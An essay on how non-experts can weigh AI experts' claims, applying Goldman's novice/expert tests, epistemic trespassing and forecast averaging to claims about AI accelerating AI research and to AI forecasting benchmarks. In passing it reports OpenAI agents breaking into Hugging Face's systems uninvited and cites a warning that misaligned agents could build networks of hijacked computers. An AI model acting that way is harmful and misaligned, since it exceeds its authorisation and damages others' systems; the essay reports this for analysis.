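People without technical training can't check most claims about AI themselves, but they can find out a fair amount about the people making those claims. That is often enough to judge claims about what AI can do now or will do next year. It helps much less with claims about whether AI will cause human extinction, because the best reason to trust an expert is a record of past success, and nobody has one on that subject.

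### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can ask whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. He lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, ratings by qualified third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

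Most expert arguments rest on claims a novice can't check, but she can watch how the experts answer each other. If one replies to every objection and the other keeps failing to reply, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the replies are right. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since well-coached witnesses have both. Written exchanges are therefore usually a better guide than televised debates.

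Degrees and other credentials are a kind of third-party rating. Goldman points out that these are also a form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but no university examines people on forecasting superhuman AI.

Goldman cites a study of cancer drugs that, like the Cochrane review, found bias towards sponsors. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, since a novice can't detect it by comparing experts within the field.

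Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to believe. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether it happens, so a novice can check an astronomer's prediction without understanding the calculations. Novices can judge AI experts the same way if those experts make short-term predictions with clear outcomes, rather than talking only about 2050.

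*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing the experts will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified view. That objection is strongest when the five tests conflict, or when the novice must rely on someone else's account of a track record. Goldman himself made only modest claims for the method, calling his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

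### Ten experts and one source

Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of saying that AI is speeding up AI research if that is true, and a 40% chance of saying so if it is false. Hearing her say it should double a listener's odds that it is true, so a listener who began at 50% would move to 67%. If nine more equally reliable experts independently reached the same view, each would double the odds again, and the listener could be 99.9% sure.

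Now suppose the other nine just repeat what the first expert says. They would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, so the listener should stay at 67%. Goldman shows that this holds even if they don't always copy her. If a colleague copies the first expert only 40% of the time, but is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when she is right, perhaps because he ran his own experiment or looked hard for flaws in her reasoning.

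In practice, most agreement between experts is partly independent. Suppose a listener is 67% confident that an expert is right, and a colleague then checks her data. If he would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5 and raises the listener's confidence to 75%. This is why a small group of people who check one another's work can deserve more trust than a large group that follows a leader.

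News reports often repeat a single source, so two reports that agree may not confirm each other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems uninvited. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the attack as part of a "joint project" with OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "experiment" by the two companies. Both were summarising the same essay by Dario Amodei. Reports on the same source can also disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cover the same Anthropic paper but give different figures in their headlines. A reader can look up the original essay or paper without technical training.

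### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the idea and found it didn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) opens with Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement outside his own field. It argues that an expert needs both the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it, and that people who have these in one field often lack them in another.

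Trespassing is hardest to notice when a question belongs to several fields at once, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. One example is whether AI will put accountants out of work, because the answer depends on what AI will be able to do and on how firms and their customers will respond.

An engineer may misjudge how AI will affect jobs. If AI lets each accountant do twice as much work, but accounting also becomes cheaper and clients buy twice as much of it, no accountants lose their jobs. An engineer might overlook the added demand and expect half of them to be laid off.

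Economists can make the opposite mistake. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do, about 4.6%, by the average saving on that work, about 14%. The economics may be sound, but the 4.6% depends on judgements about technology that date from around 2023. If AI could profitably do 30% of the work, the same formula would give more than 4%.

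Experts who judge questions outside their field can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed, though skills do sometimes carry over. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, which refraction made appear out of place. When the researchers changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction adjusted faster than those who hadn't. Similarly, an engineer's knowledge of statistics might help her read labour-market studies, but she would still have to read them.

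Experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims. An economist who says "if AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, wages will fall" is making a claim about economics, but one who says that AI will never be able to do those jobs is making a claim about engineering.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on Noahpinion, Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. He reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their own fields, which is a little unfair, since Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate other fields and objects only to confident answers. But Smith's question is a good one to ask about extinction, because no established field covers it. If safety researchers could claim it as theirs, all their critics would be trespassers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*,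 think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers admit, if the trespasser knows how and to whom to defer. A layperson can look for signs of this, such as whether an engineer who predicts mass unemployment mentions any economists.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", partly because AI now helps to build its successors. He said this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was "starting to happen" across the industry, though it still needed people. If each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, powerful AI could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest.

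Several statements about this seem to contradict one another, but most of them measure different things.

| Statement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026: AI is advancing drastically faster | Overall progress since the summer, with no figure |
| Anthropic, September 2026: Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development | Share of the work, up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5: no sustained twofold acceleration | Pace of progress |
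| METR, November 2026: 1.9 times as fast | Improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with before October 2025 |
| Ramez Naam: the tasks AI can complete at OpenAI are getting longer only slowly | Usefulness on real research tasks, June to October 2026 |

The 26% is the share of the work that Claude leads, so it doesn't show how much faster research has become. If that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did it instantly, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the figure.

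The system card and METR's estimate are also compatible, since 1.9 is less than 2. Amodei's claim fits both only because he gave no number. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a much smaller speed-up is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate.

Naam's evidence conflicts with Amodei's claim about the whole industry more than with METR's claim about Anthropic. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, or models may be improving faster on tests than in real work.

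None of these figures shows whether AI will keep accelerating its own progress, because that also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose it takes a year to double the efficiency of AI, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, the next will take 10.4 months and the one after that 9, so progress keeps accelerating. If each takes 1.8 times as much, the next will take more than 14 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping.

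The question therefore needs both engineers, who can measure how much AI helps, and economists, who have done more to study how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is roughly 15% more researchers for each successive doubling. Nobody has a figure for AI that I would trust as much. Experiments also need computing power, which may run short however fast the researchers are.

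In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts, most of them experienced in forecasting AI, and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

The two groups nearly agreed on what would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians would rise to 20.5% and 18%. According to Exame, 22 researchers wrote in a September 2026 paper that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. A layperson can therefore watch for AI succeeding on projects of that length.

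But the groups still disagreed about the consequences. The pilot covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each and the experts' was above 18%, and assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap. The exact figures mean little, because there were 18 participants and some of them read the questions differently. But the pattern matches the eight-week debate about extinction, where the two sides also agreed far more about what AI would be able to do than about how much harm it would cause.

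### Applying the tests

The main objection to claims that AI is speeding up research is that faster coding won't help much if people still have to check the code. Anthropic has largely conceded this. The Next Web reports that human review has become the company's bottleneck. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is on a path where AI makes research more efficient while people still set the direction, and it regards full self-improvement as a separate scenario.

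Another objection is that outsiders have had to take the companies' word for how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* acknowledged in June that public benchmarks couldn't show this and that measuring it required evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic then let METR examine that evidence, but removed much of it from the published report. Most company claims get less outside scrutiny than this, but the review doesn't address Naam's point.

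Agreement among company leaders is weaker evidence than it looks. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's proposal. Altman can see OpenAI's data, so his view is partly independent. Musk wrote three words and gave no reasons, so a listener learns almost nothing new about the evidence from his support. METR did its own analysis but depended on Anthropic for the data, so its view is also only partly independent.

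METR is also the closest to a qualified third party here, despite its ties to the industry. The track records are mixed. Amodei has tended to set deadlines too early, while Greenblatt and Eli Lifland expected less acceleration than METR found. The Indian Express reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anyone will be able to see by September 2027 whether this has happened, but he would not be clearly wrong if it hadn't, because he said only that it could.

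I think a layperson has good reason to believe that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, and weaker reason to believe that it is doing so across the industry. Whether the speedup will become a runaway process is still an open question.

### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by what he says. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit a statement by an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had confessed and said it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because people who admit something damaging often mix in falsehoods that help them.

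Amodei's essay needs the same scrutiny, because its claim that AI is advancing extremely fast could help Anthropic sell shares. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the company was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race, and that the leader usually loses least from a slower one. But Amodei also offered to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and, according to Outlook India, admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The offer and the admission are more believable because they could hurt the company.

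A statement is stronger evidence when people would rarely make it if it weren't true. Suppose chief executives with good evidence of danger would call for a slowdown 30% of the time, and those without it 3% of the time. Hearing such a call should then multiply a listener's odds of danger by 10. If a slowdown would also protect their companies' lead, those without good evidence might call for one 15% of the time, and the odds should only double.

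Even a costly statement, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, shows only that the speaker believes it.

### When to trust an average

A listener who can't decide between two groups can average their forecasts. Suppose one group says 80% and the other 20%. The average, 50%, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better). Someone who picks a group by tossing a coin will score either 0.04 or 0.64, with an expected score of 0.34. To expect a better score than 0.25, a listener would have to pick the more accurate group more than 65% of the time. Few laypeople have good reason to be that confident, so averaging is a sensible default for near-term capabilities and timelines.

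Averaging forecasts works less well when every group makes the same mistake. Experts, superforecasters and the public have all underestimated AI progress since 2022, so the average of their forecasts was also too low. It also doesn't make sense to give everyone equal weight when some people lack decisive evidence that others have, as outsiders did before OpenAI released o1.

For extinction, the average depends heavily on the method. In the eight-week debate, the worried group finished at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the odds on a multiplicative scale, as many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. Choosing between these methods means deciding how seriously to take the sceptics' very low number, which the listener hoped to avoid by averaging.

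### AI systems as forecasters

Laypeople may soon be able to ask an AI instead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's test of questions about future events, half drawn from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast one-off events. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on the prediction-platform questions.

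"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi, a gap as large as the one in the data could easily arise by chance between equally good forecasters (p = 0.41). But a test with few human answers can miss a real difference. The institute has human forecasts only from 2024, so it has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

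Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in defending superforecasters because it sells their services, but the objection is fair. Some superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually get ahead by luck.

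The most damaging analysis, *The Copier Line* by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), points out that both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied that price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Without the price, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have got by copying it.

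Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. I find this reasonable for the superforecasters but not for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was doing well, probably on many of the same questions the analysis used.

The published scores can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that the superforecasters were ahead on market questions in April, 80.3 to 75.8. By August they were behind, 75.6 to 76.6, according to Dominus. Their forecasts hadn't changed, and most of the drop in their score came from the way the index rescales scores as new questions resolve.

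Other evidence puts the best human forecasters slightly ahead of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used data from the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate a score of about 31 for the best AI systems and 36 for top professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found AI better than the public but worse than the best forecasters. In February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. That AI was already close by mid-2026 suggests both may have been too cautious.

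If AI does match superforecasters, laypeople will have cheap forecasts with a long public record. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 of the market questions that have since resolved, compared with 57 for the superforecasters. That would do much to solve Goldman's problem for questions that resolve within months. But ten AI systems that learned from similar text and saw the same market price are much like ten experts who all rely on one source. Some of these systems also come from companies with a stake in the answers, including xAI and Google DeepMind, and none has more of a track record on extinction than anyone else.

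### Questions to ask

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Anyone who hears an estimate of catastrophic risk should therefore ask what the forecaster assumed developers and governments would do.

| Kind of claim | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
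| Near-term capabilities | Which task, how reliably, and by what date? Who chose the test? Has anyone outside the company repeated it? |
| Timelines | What exactly must AI be able to do? What should we see in the next year if the forecast is right? How often has the speaker changed the date, and why? |
| Effects on society | Does the speaker know the industry in question, or only the technology? What has to happen between AI being able to do the work and people using it? |
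| Catastrophic risk | Is this extinction or something broader, and by when? What does the estimate assume companies and governments will do? Which step do informed opponents reject? Would the proposed policy still be worthwhile if the risk were ten times smaller? |
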